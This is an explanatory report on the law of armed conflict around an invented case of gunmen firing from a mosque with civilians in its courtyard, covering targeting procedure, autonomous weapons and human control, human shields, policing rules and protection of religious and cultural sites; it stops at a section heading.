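# Who decides to attack a crowd or a religious site used as cover: human judgement and control in targeting

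## The decision to attack and the places where machines enter it

Targeting is how an armed force chooses what to attack and matches a weapon or other response to it. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, limits that choice. It protects civilians and places of worship, which gives fighters a reason to use both as cover. When they do, someone on the other side has to decide whether to attack anyway. Software now helps with parts of that decision, and some weapons select their own targets after a person activates them, so it can be hard to identify who decided.

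In an invented case, four gunmen fire from a mosque at soldiers of an opposing army. Thirty civilians stand in the mosque's courtyard. The gunmen forced some of them to stand there, others came by choice, and most are there for reasons nobody outside knows. The soldiers' commander has an armed drone overhead.

### What the law asks of the commander

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker must tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may attack only the fighters and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature, and a civilian building can become one while someone uses it for military action. In the invented case, the gunmen are lawful targets, and the mosque may be one while they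 fire from it. The people in the courtyard are not lawful targets, though lawyers dispute whether those who came by choice have given up their protection.

An attack on a lawful target can still fail the separate test of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander has to weigh the deaths and injuries that a strike would probably cause among the thirty against what the army would immediately gain by stopping four gunmen.

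Attackers must also take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. NATO's targeting manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), defines "feasible" as practically possible in all the circumstances at the time. So the commander must check that the shots come from the mosque, consider whether a smaller weapon or a delay would spare the people in the courtyard, warn them if the fighting allows, and call off the strike if the gunmen leave.

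Article 57 puts the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats that wording as a sign that the law relies on human assessment. The duty can fall on several people, including a planner who never gives an order and an officer who approves a plan that others drew up. NATO likewise places responsibility at every level, so a junior commander who receives a target that headquarters has already approved still answers for the lawfulness of attacking it.

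### From target set to strike

When there is time, a NATO force runs its targeting as a repeating cycle. A single target goes through it roughly as follows.

1. The North Atlantic Council, in which the member governments sit, approves target sets. These are broad classes such as air defence forces, electric power or ground forces. A set can include civilian facilities, and approval of the set makes none of them a lawful target.
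2. Intelligence staff find candidates, meaning people and objects of interest within those sets.
3. Analysts develop each candidate into a file that records what it is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and why that matters. Legal advisers take part from here on, if not earlier.
4. Intelligence staff check the quality of the evidence. A board under the joint force commander, or a deputy, then validates the target against the commander's aims, the law, and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force). Some entries end up on a no-strike list instead, a register of places that the force may not attack unless a set procedure changes their status. A mosque is the kind of place that belongs on it.
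5. Staff match the validated targets with weapons and estimate the collateral damage, and the commander approves a list in order of priority. That list is a formal order to subordinate commands to engage what is on it.
6. Shortly before the attack, the force must achieve positive identification: reasonable certainty, from what the object does and where it is, that it is a valid military objective.
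7. The force engages the target, with the approval of a commander who holds "target engagement authority". Commanders can often delegate that authority downwards.
8. Staff assess the physical damage and its effect on the enemy, track civilian casualties, and recommend whether to strike again.

Being on a target list does not make something lawful to attack. NATO tells its commanders that the word "target" does not imply lawfulness, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement. Even when the damage estimate is low and within a level that superiors have authorised, the commander must still consider whether the harm to civilians would be excessive for this target.

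If the gunmen had been firing from the mosque for weeks, staff could put it through this whole process and would have time to study when the courtyard is empty. In the hypothetical case, the shooting has just begun, so they do not have that time.

### When the target appears without warning

Military manuals separate deliberate targeting, for which there is time to plan, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says it is a mistake to equate this distinction with the one between fixed and mobile targets. The mosque may have stood for centuries, but it became a military objective only a few minutes ago, so attacking it would be dynamic targeting.

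NATO divides dynamic targeting into seven steps called find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Suppose a drone's crew sees muzzle flashes in a window (find). Specialists work out exact coordinates, make a first assessment of the risks, and estimate how long the chance to strike will last (fix). The crew keeps its sensors on the building and on the movements of the civilians around it (track). Staff check the limits on collateral damage, the rules of engagement and the position of friendly forces, choose the weapon, and obtain final approval (target). The drone fires while the crew keeps watching (engage). Afterwards the force uses any opening the strike created (exploit) and works out what the strike did (assess).

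Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes this in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) as the same criteria in compressed form. That seems legally right, but in practice the compression changes who applies the criteria. Whoever is on shift now has to answer questions that a board with lawyers and analysts could have considered for days, and does much of that in one step.

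The process can be even shorter. NATO uses the category "combat engagement" for action so immediate that neither method is possible, and its targeting procedures do not limit self-defence. Soldiers under fire from the mosque may shoot back without a target file or a board, even though the building is on the no-strike list, provided that they respect IHL. A corporal with a rifle, a drone crew in contact with an officer and a headquarters with a week to plan may all have to decide whether to attack the same mosque, and the same three rules apply to each of them.

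### Where a machine can take over

Machines can enter this process at five points. The first is finding: software can search drone video or intercepted signals for signs of gunfire faster than a room of analysts. The second is nominating, in which software compares possible targets and selects or ranks some for a person to consider. The third is estimating harm. Collateral damage analysts already model the effects of different weapons and times of attack, using a US method that NATO has adopted on the condition that it should aid the commander's judgement and not replace it. An estimate for the mosque would be of little use if a person or machine had miscounted the thirty people or had counted them an hour ago. Nobody can determine from a headcount alone whether their deaths would be excessive.

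The remaining two points are selecting the particular target and firing at it. A machine that does both can attack without anyone having approved that target, and most definitions class it as an autonomous weapon.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or assesses possible targets for a human who decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It compares its sensor data with a target profile, a set of characteristics that it treats as indicating a target. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that Sari describes for the Lieber Institute. Its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the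 Harpy breaks off its attack. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are military objectives and how close a match must be, but nobody chooses the particular radar that it hits.

Whether a weapon is autonomous in this sense does not depend on whether it looks like a robot or uses artificial intelligence (AI). The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons because a mine "fires" at whatever sets off its sensor. It also counts ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles. The operator of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about targets and force, as the Turkish news outlet Anews pointed out in November 2026. Such a drone is not autonomous, however advanced it looks. A missile that locks on to a target a person has already chosen is not autonomous either.

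According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. A mosque that fighters are firing from is a very different target. It is a military objective only because of how it is being used, and it may stop being one within minutes. The ICRC doubts that a generalised target profile can capture objectives of this kind, because so much depends on context. It is hard to see what the profile would be, since a sensor can match the shape of a radar or the heat of an engine, but a mosque has the same shape whether people are firing from it or praying in it.

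The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less clear than their definitions suggest, because the same software can be used in both. If software recommends the mosque's window as a target and the drone's operator approves, that is decision support. If the software is instead connected to the drone's weapon release and no approval is needed, the whole arrangement is an autonomous weapon. For this reason, *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, argues that governments should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

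Official definitions do not go that far, and they differ from one another. The United States adopted the phrase "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" in 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The current US directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), excludes mines, which the ICRC includes. It also excludes any system that is not a weapon system, which seems to leave out targeting software that only advises. Sari notes for the Lieber Institute that negotiators in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons removed the word "identify" from their draft definition in May 2025 and put it back that December. The US directive may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns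 about any revision that would curtail human judgement over the use of force.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role while the machine operates. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person acts. The drone's operator sees the mosque on a screen and must press a button to fire. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The operator's button now prevents the strike, and the machine's speed determines how long the operator has to press it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, so the commander's last choice is whether to launch.

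US planners have begun to write about moving between these arrangements. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV in June 2026, describes an unpublished revision of the US targeting manual from April. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and says there will be systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

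The two statements are compatible, since one concerns the future and the other the present. But the official's assurance covers less than it appears to, because people usually apply terms like "in the loop" to the moment of firing. An officer can be fully in the loop at that moment and still see only the mosque the software found and the software's estimate of how many people are in the courtyard, with no time to look at anything else.

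### Who decided, and when?

Suppose the drone fires and kills the gunmen and eleven of the thirty civilians. Who decided to attack, and at which step?

Several parties could be said to have decided to attack. Governments approved the target set, but they had never heard of this mosque. The officer with engagement authority approved the strike, perhaps relying on a recommendation that a program produced in seconds. The operator could have held fire on seeing a child run across the courtyard. If the drone was an autonomous weapon, the decision most naturally belongs to whoever activated it. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation and that the user must judge every possible strike in advance. Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying a target before the machine has selected it.

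No single step may count as the decision to attack. A choice made early, such as how close a match the software needs before it flags someone as a gunman, can determine what everyone later sees and approves. The question then is what each person in the chain knew, how long they had, and whether they could have stopped the attack.

The evidence on targeting decisions comes from very different kinds of sources. Treaties and manuals set out who is supposed to decide, and on what information, though the latest US targeting manual is not public. Lawyers and philosophers argue about whether a person must make these judgements. Experimenters can vary what a machine recommends and see whether people check it, but in much calmer conditions than combat. Records of treaty talks show what governments will accept, which differs from what their forces do. Inquiries into real strikes come closest to establishing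 who decided and what that person believed, at least where investigators could obtain the military's records. Reports on weapons and software already in use should be the most direct evidence about machines, but Anews observed that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

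## What the law says about attacking people used as shields

If the gunmen in the mosque are using the people in the courtyard as cover, they are breaking the law. The opposing commander still has the same legal duties to those people as before the shooting started. Lawyers mostly agree on both points, but they disagree about whether a shield's death counts as much as any other civilian death, and whether people who came by choice have given up their protection.

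### The rules on shields

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few other listed groups of fighters. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The presence of some fighters does not change the civilian character of the population around them, so four gunmen in a courtyard of thirty people do not make the crowd a target. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take "a direct part in hostilities".

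Article 51(7) bans human shields. Nobody may use the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from attack, and the parties may not direct civilians' movements for that purpose. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law at the US Naval War College, treats shielding as a form of "counter-targeting", a US intelligence term for any means of keeping an enemy from finding or destroying a target. Unlike camouflage and bunkers, which are also counter-targeting, a human shield works only against an enemy who cares about the person used as a shield or about the law.

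The Protocol governs wars between states, while many fights around mosques are between a state and an armed group. Customary law, which binds states through their general practice rather than through a treaty, fills most of that gap. ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields* concludes that custom bans the use of human shields in both kinds of conflict, and reports no official practice to the contrary. In wars between states, using shields is also a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. In 1995, before that court existed, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia upheld a charge that Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić had used UN peacekeepers as shields by holding them at ammunition bunkers, a radar site and a communications centre that NATO might bomb.

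Shielding in the legal sense requires intent. On the ICRC's reading, someone must deliberately bring civilians and a military objective together with the specific aim of preventing an attack. *Human shields*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, distinguishes active shielding, moving civilians to the target, from passive shielding, moving the target to civilians. Shielding is active when gunmen march people into a mosque's courtyard, and passive when they choose the mosque because people are already there. Gunmen who choose it for its thick walls and view of the road are not using shields, though they may be neglecting Article 58, which requires each side to do what it feasibly can to keep civilians away from military objectives.

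The thirty people in the courtyard are civilians in all three cases. The gunmen's intent determines whether the gunmen have committed a crime, but it does not by itself reduce the commander's obligations to those civilians.

### Why one side's breach does not free the other

Under Article 51(8), a violation by one side does not release the other from its obligations to civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. These obligations cannot work like an ordinary contract, which one party can often stop performing when the other breaches it, because the civilians who would be harmed did not commit the violation. Without Article 51(8), the gunmen could remove the legal protection of the thirty people in the courtyard by hiding behind them.

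The gunmen gain no immunity either, so the commander may still attack them, subject to proportionality and precautions. When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) also requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. If a truck two streets away is bringing the gunmen ammunition, and destroying it would stop their fire nearly as well with less danger to civilians, the commander should attack the truck instead.

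The United States has never ratified the Protocol, so arguments about American strikes depend on customary law. *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law*, a guide from the online law journal Just Security, notes that some states contest whether particular rules have become customary. But the principle that the attacker remains bound by the law has wide support. Adil Haque, a legal scholar who has criticized US policy in several Just Security articles, cites Israel's Supreme Court, which holds that harm to civilians forced to serve as shields must still satisfy proportionality. *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts* (Bouchié de Belle, 2009) likewise argues that shields are civilians, that attackers may not target them, and that the enemy's use of them does not change the attacker's obligations.

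An accusation of shielding can be true without settling whether a strike was lawful, but governments have an interest in blurring the two questions. Van Schaack (2016), in *Human Shields*, describes how the Tamil Tigers' manipulation of civilians in Sri Lanka's civil war became a defence for the government's own indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks.

### Whether forced shields count in full

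The US Department of Defense issued its *Law of War Manual*, the main legal guidance for American forces, in June 2015. In another piece for Just Security, Haque quotes its wording on harm to human shields, which "would be understood not to prohibit attacks under the proportionality rule". Read literally, this means that attackers need not count harm to any shields when judging proportionality, whether the shields volunteered, were forced or did not know they were being used. Haque objected that on this reading US forces could lawfully kill scores of captive civilians to reach a target of little importance.

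The US Department of Defense changed its position in December 2016. Under the revised text, human shields are generally civilians whom the proportionality rule protects (Defence Online, 2016). The new wording also requires feasible precautions to reduce the risk to them, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*.

The revised Manual is still disputed. In Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual*, Haque pieces together the new position from provisions scattered across the Manual. Harm to shields can now make an attack unlawful. But if the shields are voluntary, the attacker may consider the defender's responsibility for using them when deciding whether the harm is excessive. This lets the attacker give the harm less weight, but the Manual does not specify how much less. It also does not expressly rule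 this out for forced shields, a point Haque thinks is too important to leave to inference.

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, takes a more favourable view of the revision. In *No Good Options Against ISIS Barbarism* he suggests that it may give a legal basis for using force more aggressively against groups that hide behind shields. He points to its wording that the party using shields "assumes responsibility for their injury". He also cites W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who put the main responsibility for such deaths on the defender. Behind this position is the worry that if every shield counts in full, a group can gain more protection by seizing more civilians, and the tactic works because the attacker obeys the law.

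Haque's reply in Just Security has several steps:

- Responsibility is not a fixed quantity that the two sides divide. The gunmen answer fully for putting people in the line of fire, and the commander answers fully for firing.
- Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage. The gunmen's illegal conduct makes a death in the courtyard no smaller and the advantage of stopping them no larger.
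- Only "concrete and direct" advantage counts. The hope that ignoring today's shields will discourage the next group from taking any is too speculative to go on the scale.

The last step answers the incentives argument, because the treaty's wording plainly excludes distant benefits. The middle step is easier to challenge. Haque accepts the Manual's statement that judging excessiveness involves moral as well as military judgement, so one could argue that the defender's wrongdoing is a relevant moral consideration. Even so, it is hard to see why that wrongdoing should count against the defender's captives, and the case for counting forced shields in full looks much stronger.

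British guidance is often cited on the other side. The UK's manual keeps the attacker's duties in place but allows the enemy's unlawful activity to be considered in judging whether the loss "was proportionate". Haque points out that this wording is in the past tense. The passage also closely tracks one by A.P.V. Rogers, the manual's general editor, about what a tribunal should weigh in the attacker's favour. So it may be advice to judges reviewing a strike rather than permission for a commander planning one. A court may reasonably acquit an officer whose misjudgement was not clear-cut, but it does not follow that officers may deliberately cause slightly more harm than the rule allows.

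In *Misdirected* (2017), Haque still thought the revision had only partly corrected the Manual. The Department updated it again in July 2023. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, describes the main change as a presumption of civilian status. The official announcement, in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), covers how forces assess information and verify targets but does not mention shields. The 2016 wording on shields therefore appears to be unchanged.

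### Whether volunteers lose their protection

A separate argument, which does not depend on any discount, applies to people who chose to stand in the courtyard. If shielding is direct participation in hostilities, these volunteers lose their protection for as long as they do it. Their deaths would then not count in the proportionality assessment, and an attacker could in principle aim at them.

Haque sets out three positions in Just Security on when voluntary shielding counts as direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC holds that it does only if it creates a physical obstacle to attacking a lawful target. Other experts would also count a legal obstacle, meaning that the volunteers' presence would otherwise make the attack disproportionate. Haque's own test is narrower than the ICRC's because it also requires the physical obstacle to be an integral part of a military operation that is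 likely to cause serious harm directly.

If the volunteers link arms across the mosque's gate while soldiers try to enter on foot, they are physically in the way, so on the ICRC's test they may be taking a direct part in hostilities. On Haque's test, it also matters whether their blockade is an integral part of the gunmen's operation. If the attack comes from an armed drone instead, the volunteers block nothing, because a missile can pass over their heads. Only the experts who count legal obstacles as well as physical ones would say the volunteers have then lost their protection.

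The legal-obstacle view is close to circular. It holds that a volunteer's life should stop counting in law because she hinders a drone, but she hinders the drone only because her life counts, and would no longer be an obstacle if it didn't. The view still has some appeal, because a volunteer can help the gunmen as effectively by standing under a drone as by blocking a gate, and may intend to do so.

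The 2016 revision of the US Manual does not clearly adopt one of these positions. It states that voluntary shields may in some cases be taking a direct part in hostilities, but the general discussion it refers to does not mention shielding. Haque points out that the provision might mean only that volunteers lose protection for something they do besides shielding, such as carrying ammunition.

### The courtyard in numbers

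Suppose the gunmen forced eight of the thirty people in the courtyard to stand there. Another six came by choice to protect the gunmen, and nobody outside knows why the other sixteen are there. Staff estimate that a missile through the mosque's window would kill eleven civilians: three who were forced to be there, two who volunteered and six whose reasons are unknown.

The table shows how many deaths the commander would weigh under each view. The one-half discount is invented, because neither the US nor the British manual gives a rate. The second column treats the six unknown people as ordinary civilians, and the third as volunteers.

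| View | Unknown six as ordinary civilians | Unknown six as volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Only physical obstruction ends protection; no discount | 11 | 11 |
| Volunteers count at half; everyone else in full | 10 | 7 |
| Volunteers do not count; everyone else in full | 9 | 3 |
| All shields count at half | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| No shields count (the literal reading of the 2015 Manual) | 6 | 0 |

The legal dispute changes the civilian death count less than the assumption about the six people who may or may not have volunteered. If the commander treats those six as ordinary civilians, the legal views differ by at most five deaths. Under the view that volunteers do not count, assuming that the six are volunteers lowers the count by six, to the zero in the bottom right corner, even though the strike kills eleven people.

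None of these figures shows whether the strike would be lawful, because no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. In Just Security, Haque contrasts a senior commander, whose death may justify harm to many civilians, with a single ordinary fighter, whose death would not. Stopping four gunmen who have trapped a platoon in the open brings a greater military advantage than stopping four who are firing at soldiers behind a wall. Informed people can still disagree about whether eleven deaths would be excessive in either case, and experiments have tested how much they disagree.

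The duty to take precautions may decide the matter before the commander weighs proportionality, and it is the step most likely to save lives. Suppose a smaller missile would stop the gunmen just as surely and kill two civilians instead of eleven. If it is available, Article 57 requires the commander to use it, even if eleven deaths would not have been excessive. The commander must also wait twenty minutes if the courtyard is about to empty and the soldiers can safely hold out.

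### What the commander can know

Several views in the table depend on facts that a drone crew cannot see. The crew can count people, at least roughly, follow their movements, and see whether anyone is physically blocking a gate. It may see a rifle, and seeing someone fire one is good evidence that the person is fighting. Not seeing a rifle proves little because, as Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) notes, fighters may discard uniforms and other visible signs of their status. If this leaves doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires that the person be considered one.

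Coercion is harder to establish, and intent is harder still. A camera might record gunmen pushing people through the gate, but a woman standing calmly by the wall may be there because someone threatened her son an hour ago. To call her a voluntary shield, the commander must know that she stayed by choice and did so to protect the gunmen. She might instead be guarding the building, looking for a relative, or too frightened to cross the road. Haque cites the scholar Janina Dill, who says attackers often cannot know whether people stayed by choice or what they intended.

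Even people who openly volunteer as shields can have mixed purposes. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Iraqi government encouraged foreign pacifists to take up positions at or near sites such as oil refineries and power stations. Most observers would have called them voluntary shields. According to Bouchié de Belle, they had come essentially to protect civilian property, and they soon left the country.

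The physical-obstacle test has a practical advantage because it depends largely on conduct that others can observe. Under the legal-obstacle test, a commander must judge strangers' intentions from above, in minutes, and benefits from a mistaken guess because it lowers the casualty count.

Some experts would presume that nobody is a voluntary shield without decisive evidence. Haque observes that attackers hardly ever have such evidence, so in practice the presumption would lead them to count every shield in full when assessing proportionality. Article 50(1) does not quite supply this presumption, because it covers doubt about whether someone is a civilian, not doubt about whether a civilian is acting as a shield willingly. In 2016, Haque thought the US Manual's approach could not rest on such a presumption at all, because the Manual still rejected a presumption of civilian status in cases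 of doubt. The 2023 update removed that obstacle, but presuming that someone is a civilian does not settle whether they are there willingly.

Better drafting could close that gap, and governments could agree on whether creating a legal obstacle to an attack counts as direct participation in hostilities. But a drone crew cannot learn from any rule why a particular woman is standing by a wall. Governments can specify in law who gets the benefit of the doubt, and the commander then has to acknowledge that doubt honestly when deciding whether to attack.

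### When police rules apply to a crowd

The law of armed conflict accepts that some civilians may die in an attack on a lawful target, but the rules for law enforcement are much stricter. As Human Rights Watch summarises them, force must be necessary and in proportion to the threat, and officers may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. In law enforcement, "proportionality" means weighing force against the danger that a person poses, not against military advantage.

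Under UN principles from 1990, law enforcement officers may never use firearms to disperse a non-violent assembly. In a violent one, they may use them only when less dangerous means are not practicable, to the minimum extent necessary, and against threats such as imminent death or serious injury. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, adds that officers policing an assembly may never fire indiscriminately or in automatic mode. Violence by a few people in a crowd does not make the others violent.

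Outside armed conflict, police rules on the use of force always apply, even if the government sends soldiers. During an armed conflict, human rights law continues to apply, but the law of armed conflict supplies the more specific rules for fighting. The difficult cases arise when soldiers also do police work, as they may during an occupation or a state of emergency. No treaty sets out a test for telling fighting from policing. A sensible approach is to ask whom the force is aimed at and why. Force against enemy fighters falls under the rules for fighting, and force to control or move a civilian crowd falls under police rules.

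Suppose the four gunmen escape through the back of the mosque while the thirty people stay, shouting at the soldiers and blocking the gate. The soldiers no longer have an enemy there, so they have no military advantage to weigh against a civilian death. They can talk, wait, or push through with the least force that works. If one man aims a pistol at a soldier, the soldier may shoot him if nothing less would stop him, but his threat does not permit anyone to fire at the others.

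If the gunmen come back and shoot from behind the crowd, both sets of rules may apply at almost the same time. A missile aimed at the gunmen falls under the rules on hostilities, and shots fired to clear people from the gate fall under police rules. The difference also affects which weapons the soldiers may use. Human Rights Watch reports the Human Rights Committee's position that fully autonomous weapons must never be used to police an assembly if they can use lethal force against the people in it without meaningful human intervention. The law of armed conflict has no equally specific ban on using such weapons against the gunmen.

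## What the law says about attacking a religious site used as cover

Even if the courtyard were empty, the commander would need a legal justification for attacking the mosque. How strong it must be depends on whether the mosque is an ordinary place of worship or important cultural heritage. For some heritage sites, treaties also specify how senior the deciding officer must be, which Article 57 does not.

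### Ordinary mosques and heritage mosques

A mosque is a civilian object, and nobody may target it unless it becomes a military objective. Heritage sites have the same general protection (Charlier and Mustafayev, 2022). Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) also covers places of worship, homes, schools and similar buildings. If it is doubtful whether one is being used to contribute effectively to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. So if the drone crew cannot tell whether the muzzle flashes came from the mosque's window or from a roof behind it, the commander must treat the mosque as a civilian building.

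The customary rules compiled by the ICRC also require special care to avoid damaging religious buildings. Under the Rome Statute, deliberately attacking one is a war crime unless it is a military objective.

Some places of worship have further protection as heritage. Article 53 of Additional Protocol I covers those "which constitute the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples". It bans acts of hostility against them, their use in support of the military effort, and reprisals against them. Article 16 of Additional Protocol II, the companion treaty for civil wars, also protects heritage sites and places of worship. The 1954 Hague Convention protects property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people", which can include religious monuments (as printed in an Irish statute, the Oireachtas' *Protection of Cultural Property in the event of Armed Conflict (Hague Convention)*,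 2017). The ICRC reads the two Protocols as covering only very important property, a smaller group than the Convention covers.

Religious use alone does not make a building heritage under these treaties. A fourteenth-century mosque with famous tilework is probably cultural property, but a concrete mosque from the 1990s is probably an ordinary civilian object. A plain shrine could still count as spiritual heritage under Article 53 if enough people revere it.

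A drone crew may be unable to tell whether the mosque it is looking at falls under the stricter rules. The Convention provides an emblem for marking cultural property, but most states do not use it, according to O'Keefe, Péron and colleagues (2016) in *Protection of Cultural Property*, a UNESCO military manual. They add that the well-known international lists contain only a tiny fraction of the sites that the law protects. Judging a site's importance is a job for experts, and local religious leaders can help. An army therefore has to find out which buildings the stricter rules cover and record them, for instance on a no-strike list, before anyone fires from them.

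### How a mosque loses its protection

Military use makes a mosque a military objective only if the use contributes to actual combat, as O'Keefe and colleagues stress, and attacking the building would bring a definite advantage. A sniper in a minaret will often meet both conditions, but armed guards posted only to protect the building do not.

Article 53 bans any use of heritage sites in support of the "military effort". Fighters who recruit volunteers in a historic mosque may therefore be breaking the law without making the mosque a military objective.

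A commander may attack an ordinary mosque once it has become a military objective, subject to proportionality and precautions. Article 4 of the 1954 Convention gives cultural property further protection. It forbids both sides to attack such property, or to use it in ways likely to expose it to damage, unless military necessity "imperatively requires" a waiver.

The Convention does not explain what makes a necessity imperative. A later treaty does, the Second Protocol of 1999, which states must join separately. (It supplements the Hague Convention and has nothing to do with Additional Protocol II, so it is called the 1999 Protocol here.) Under its Article 6, an army may invoke necessity to attack cultural property only when, and for as long as, two conditions hold:

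- The property "has, by its function, been made into a military objective".
- No feasible alternative would bring a similar military advantage.

The second condition makes an attack on the building a last resort. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that soldiers might go around the site, surround it and wait for a surrender, or use snipers against the fighters inside. The condition goes beyond the duty in Article 57(3) to pick the target that endangers civilians least, because under the 1999 Protocol the alternative may be to attack nothing.

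The ban in Article 53 of Additional Protocol I has no exception for necessity, but it applies "without prejudice" to the Hague Convention, which does have one. Blue Shield, an organisation that works to protect heritage in war, interprets this in its guide *The Geneva Conventions 1949 and Additional Protocols 1977* to mean that states party to both treaties can still rely on the Convention's exception. The ICRC likewise accepts that an attack may be lawful if the site has become a military objective and imperative necessity requires it.

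### Warning, and the return of protection

For an ordinary mosque, the duty to warn comes from Article 57 and applies only if the attack may affect civilians. If the mosque and its surroundings were empty of civilians, the commander would not have to warn anyone.

To protect cultural property, the 1999 Protocol requires an army to give an effective advance warning before attacking it, whenever circumstances permit. O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons for the warning. The enemy may stop using the site, in which case the attacker must spare it. If the enemy keeps using it, there may still be time to protect the building or remove what is inside. Article 6 does not expressly require the attacker to wait for an answer, but a warning ten seconds before impact could achieve neither purpose.

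Stricter rules apply to sites under "enhanced protection", a status that a committee of states grants to heritage of the greatest importance for humanity. Unless acting in immediate self-defence, the attacker must first demand that the enemy stop using the site, and must give it reasonable time to comply. The treaty does not specify a number of hours, but O'Keefe and colleagues say the period must be realistic.

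The rules on warnings protect a civilian hospital more strongly than a mosque. Under Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, a civilian hospital loses its protection only after the enemy has ignored a warning. A mosque can become a military objective without a warning, though giving one is a precaution before an attack.

The mosque regains its protection when the military use ends. If the gunmen leave, the commander may not destroy it, even if they fired from it all morning. Reprisals against it are also unlawful. Article 7 of the 1999 Protocol requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected cultural property.

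A building can be a military objective through its "purpose", which O'Keefe and colleagues define as its intended future use. Good evidence that the gunmen will return might therefore make an ordinary mosque a target before they are back inside. A mosque under enhanced protection can become a target only through its actual use.

### The officer who must decide

Treaty law assigns some of these decisions to officers at a stated level of command. The relevant clauses apply to different groups of sites:

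- **Cultural property in general.** Under Article 6(c) of the 1999 Protocol, a decision to rely on imperative military necessity "shall only be taken by an officer commanding a force" of battalion size or larger, "or a force smaller in size where circumstances do not permit otherwise".
- **Sites under special protection.** Article 11(2) of the 1954 Convention allows an army to withdraw a site's immunity "only in exceptional cases of unavoidable military necessity", and only while the necessity lasts. That necessity "can be established only by the officer commanding a force" that is "the equivalent of a division in size or larger".
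- **Sites under enhanced protection.** Article 13(2)(c) of the 1999 Protocol requires that "the attack is ordered at the highest operational level of command". The exception applies where circumstances do not permit this "due to requirements of immediate self-defence".

A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers under a lieutenant colonel, and a division has many thousands under a general. The "highest operational level" has no fixed rank. O'Keefe and colleagues take it to mean the highest level of military decision-making on combat operations, which must be above that of a battalion commander.

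The division clause rarely applies to a site that the enemy is using as cover, even though it looks the most demanding. It governs only cases outside Article 11(1), which releases an attacker from the duty to respect a site's immunity while the other side is violating that duty. Firing from the mosque would be such a violation if the gunmen belonged to the army of a state party. The attacker would have to ask them to stop, whenever possible, but would not need a general's decision. The law would be less clear if the gunmen belonged to an armed group, because Article 11(1) refers only to violations by states party to the Convention. The clause also covers few sites, because special protection is open to only a limited number of places on an international register, according to Blue Shield's *Armed Conflict Protocols*.

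Both exceptions in the 1999 Protocol matter in fast-moving fighting. The battalion clause lets a less senior officer decide, but it still requires an officer. For sites under enhanced protection, the self-defence exception removes the requirements for an order from the highest level of command, a warning and time to comply, and it does not specify who must decide instead. Article 4 seems to fill that gap, because it keeps the general rules on cultural property in force alongside those on enhanced protection. If so, an officer in command of some force must decide even in an emergency.

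Overheid.nl's *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, records how some governments understand these exceptions. Canada states that if protecting its forces makes it unfeasible to wait for a battalion commander, a less senior officer may decide. France states that it will not let the clause on enhanced protection prevent it from using the means it considers indispensable against an immediate threat. Both readings give commanders considerable discretion in a firefight, but neither removes a human decision.

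### Which military powers the clauses bind

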